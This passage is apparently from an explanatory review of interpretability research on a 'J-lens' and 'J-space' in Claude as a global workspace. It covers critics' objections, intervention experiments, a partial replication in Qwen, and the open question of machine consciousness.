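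Hoel sees the same problem in the J-lens, which measures how strongly an activation disposes a model to output certain words and so is bound to find contents the model can report. Hoel notes that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what a model is about to output, recovers much the same structure. On this view, ignition is just the model settling on an interpretation, and broadcast just means that later layers tend to use highly reportable information.

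*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* anticipates part of this objection. It looks for five properties of a workspace: its contents can be reported, controlled, used in reasoning, and applied to many tasks, and automatic processing can bypass it. The method builds in only the first property. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the link to report is therefore expected, but say they were surprised to find the other four. Hoel replies to this kind of defence by asking how information could be reportable without also being available for reasoning and generalisation.

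What a model can report may differ from what it uses to reach an answer. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used. A model could likewise prepare the word "spider" for possible use in a reply while working out the number of legs by some other route, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

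The objection has different force against different results:

| Result | Does the way the lens was built explain it? |
|---|---|
| Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" makes Claude name rugby | Largely, since each vector is defined by its tendency to make Claude say that word |
| Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6 | No, since the vector for "ant" is defined by its effect on "ant", not on "6" |
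| Putting 63 in place of two different intermediate results leads to two different answers | No, since the same vector would have to favour both answers |
| Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the language Claude names but not the language it writes | No, since a vector with a strong general influence on output should affect both |

The objection is stronger against the claim that the J-space is special. Butlin and colleagues make a milder version of this point, arguing that the J-lens selects directions that can have large effects, so it may be no surprise that they influence many parts of the model. The same worry applies to the finding that swapping the J-space part of a concept changes Claude's conclusions more often than swapping the rest.

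Gurnee and colleagues measured this influence directly. They took the MLP, the component of each layer that processes every position separately, and compared its response to a J-lens vector with its response to random directions of the same length:

gain(*v*) = |MLP(*v*)| / median |MLP(random direction)|

The gain was about 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the workspace layers, and fell again near the end. The team built the lens the same way at every layer, so selection alone does not obviously explain the rise, although the lens is also less reliable in the early layers. The team had a better control for attention heads. They rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors, which changed the vectors' directions but preserved their relations to one another. The heads best at relaying the original vectors clearly outperformed those best at relaying the rotated ones.

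An even better control would use directions that affect Claude's output as strongly as the J-lens vectors but do not correspond to words. If these were equally useful for reasoning, the J-space would be less special than it looks, but the spider experiment would still show that Claude uses a concept it never writes.

### Is the structure just what training should produce?

An AI researcher who commented on Hoel's article calls the work a standard finding about how models represent information. The commenter argues that any network that has to work in several steps should keep its intermediate results in a form that many components can reuse. On this view, calling that a global workspace adds nothing, and only sharp ignition would set a workspace apart.

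Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also expected such a structure, and Nanda's commentary explains why. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model looks up "basketball" and "Chicago" before the text shows which fact will be needed. Many later circuits might use "basketball", and they can do so most easily if it always has the same direction, much as programmers use a standard format to exchange data between parts of a program. Training also pushes that direction to line up with the output word, because the link to the word "basketball" recurs across prompts, while other influences vary and tend to cancel out.

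Gurnee and colleagues agree with much of this. They found the J-space in a base model and conclude that learning to predict the next token is enough to produce it. The disagreement is mainly about what the argument implies. Nanda takes it as a reason to believe that the structure exists, while the commenter takes it as a reason not to compare the structure with the brain.

This objection does not undermine the swap experiments, because an expected structure is still real. It does weaken the inference from "Claude has reusable intermediate results" to "Claude is organised like a brain", which needs results that global workspace theory predicts and efficient reuse does not. The best candidate so far is a test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers made Claude worse at avoiding the word but not at naming the country. Efficient reuse gives no obvious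 reason to expect that difference. Nanda accepts that the workspace idea led to some useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into results after the fact.

### One workspace, or many useful representations?

Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system. Some might be available because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, with little influence on each other. To form what they call a unified stream, the representations would need shared mechanisms that control which ones enter the stream and what effects they have. A full global workspace would also need modules for the stream to connect.

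Whether a model has one shared system with a single limit, or many small ones with separate limits, matters for the comparison with working memory. The interference between thinking about fruit and doing a calculation is some evidence of a shared system, since the two have little else in common. But Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space, and Butlin and colleagues conclude that there are signs of a unified stream but no proof.

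Another kind of evidence comes from comparing the model's layers. For each layer of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how similar every J-lens vector was to every other, and then compared these patterns between layers. The layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short final block. Hoel considers this one of the few parts of the work that could have turned out otherwise, because the team calculated the lens separately for each layer. Hoel also cites someone else's analysis of open models, which used Anthropic's code and found no such clear blocks, but cautions that it was not an exact replication. If models without the blocks behave much like Claude, the blocks cannot explain the behaviour.

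That is a fair objection to treating three sharp blocks of layers as the sign of a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are. But the objection does not undermine the swaps, which only require a concept to be usable in some layers, even if those layers have no clear borders.

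Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce a range of the experiments in Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results varied:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping a silently chosen item before the model names it | A weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
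| Finding and swapping English concepts behind answers in other languages | Reproduced |
| Swapping the intermediate step in two-hop questions | A weak effect; swapping the answer itself worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not reproduced |
| Blocks of layers | Four or five overlapping bands |

The failures matter because planned rhymes and arithmetic are some of the best evidence that Claude uses results it has not written down. The team thinks mistakes in its set-up or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. The two-hop result is less of a concern, since Wang and Reid later successfully swapped intermediate concepts in about half of their trials with the same model. Anthropic has released its code and prompts, so anyone can run such tests on open models, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude's internal activity.

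Some of Qwen's tokens are Chinese phrases that mean "what does it mean". The team found that the J-lens often listed these tokens when a sentence was ambiguous, which the original work had not reported. When the team suppressed them, Qwen tended to miss the point of ambiguous text. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice instead of recognising the pun. The team chose its examples by hand and calls the finding preliminary. This result suggests that a model's workspace can represent what the model needs to work out as well as what it is thinking about.

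### Would a workspace mean that Claude has experiences?

Evidence for a functional workspace shows what Claude can use information for, but does not settle whether having that information feels like anything to Claude. Some philosophers and scientists think that experience is just this availability of information, and Dehaene and Naccache expect the apparent gap between the two to disappear once researchers understand how conscious information is processed. Others think that experience also requires a living body, biological cells or some other feature that Claude lacks, and no result about the J-space could show that they are wrong. Claude's descriptions of its experiences do not help much. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, these descriptions became flatter and more mechanical, but so did Claude's description of a person who had just opened a letter from someone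 they had not heard from in years. The J-space evidently supports talk about other people's experiences as well as Claude's own. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain but think the findings should make people modestly more inclined to believe that language models are conscious. *J-Space*, a technical introduction to the method, concludes that the work demonstrates neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.
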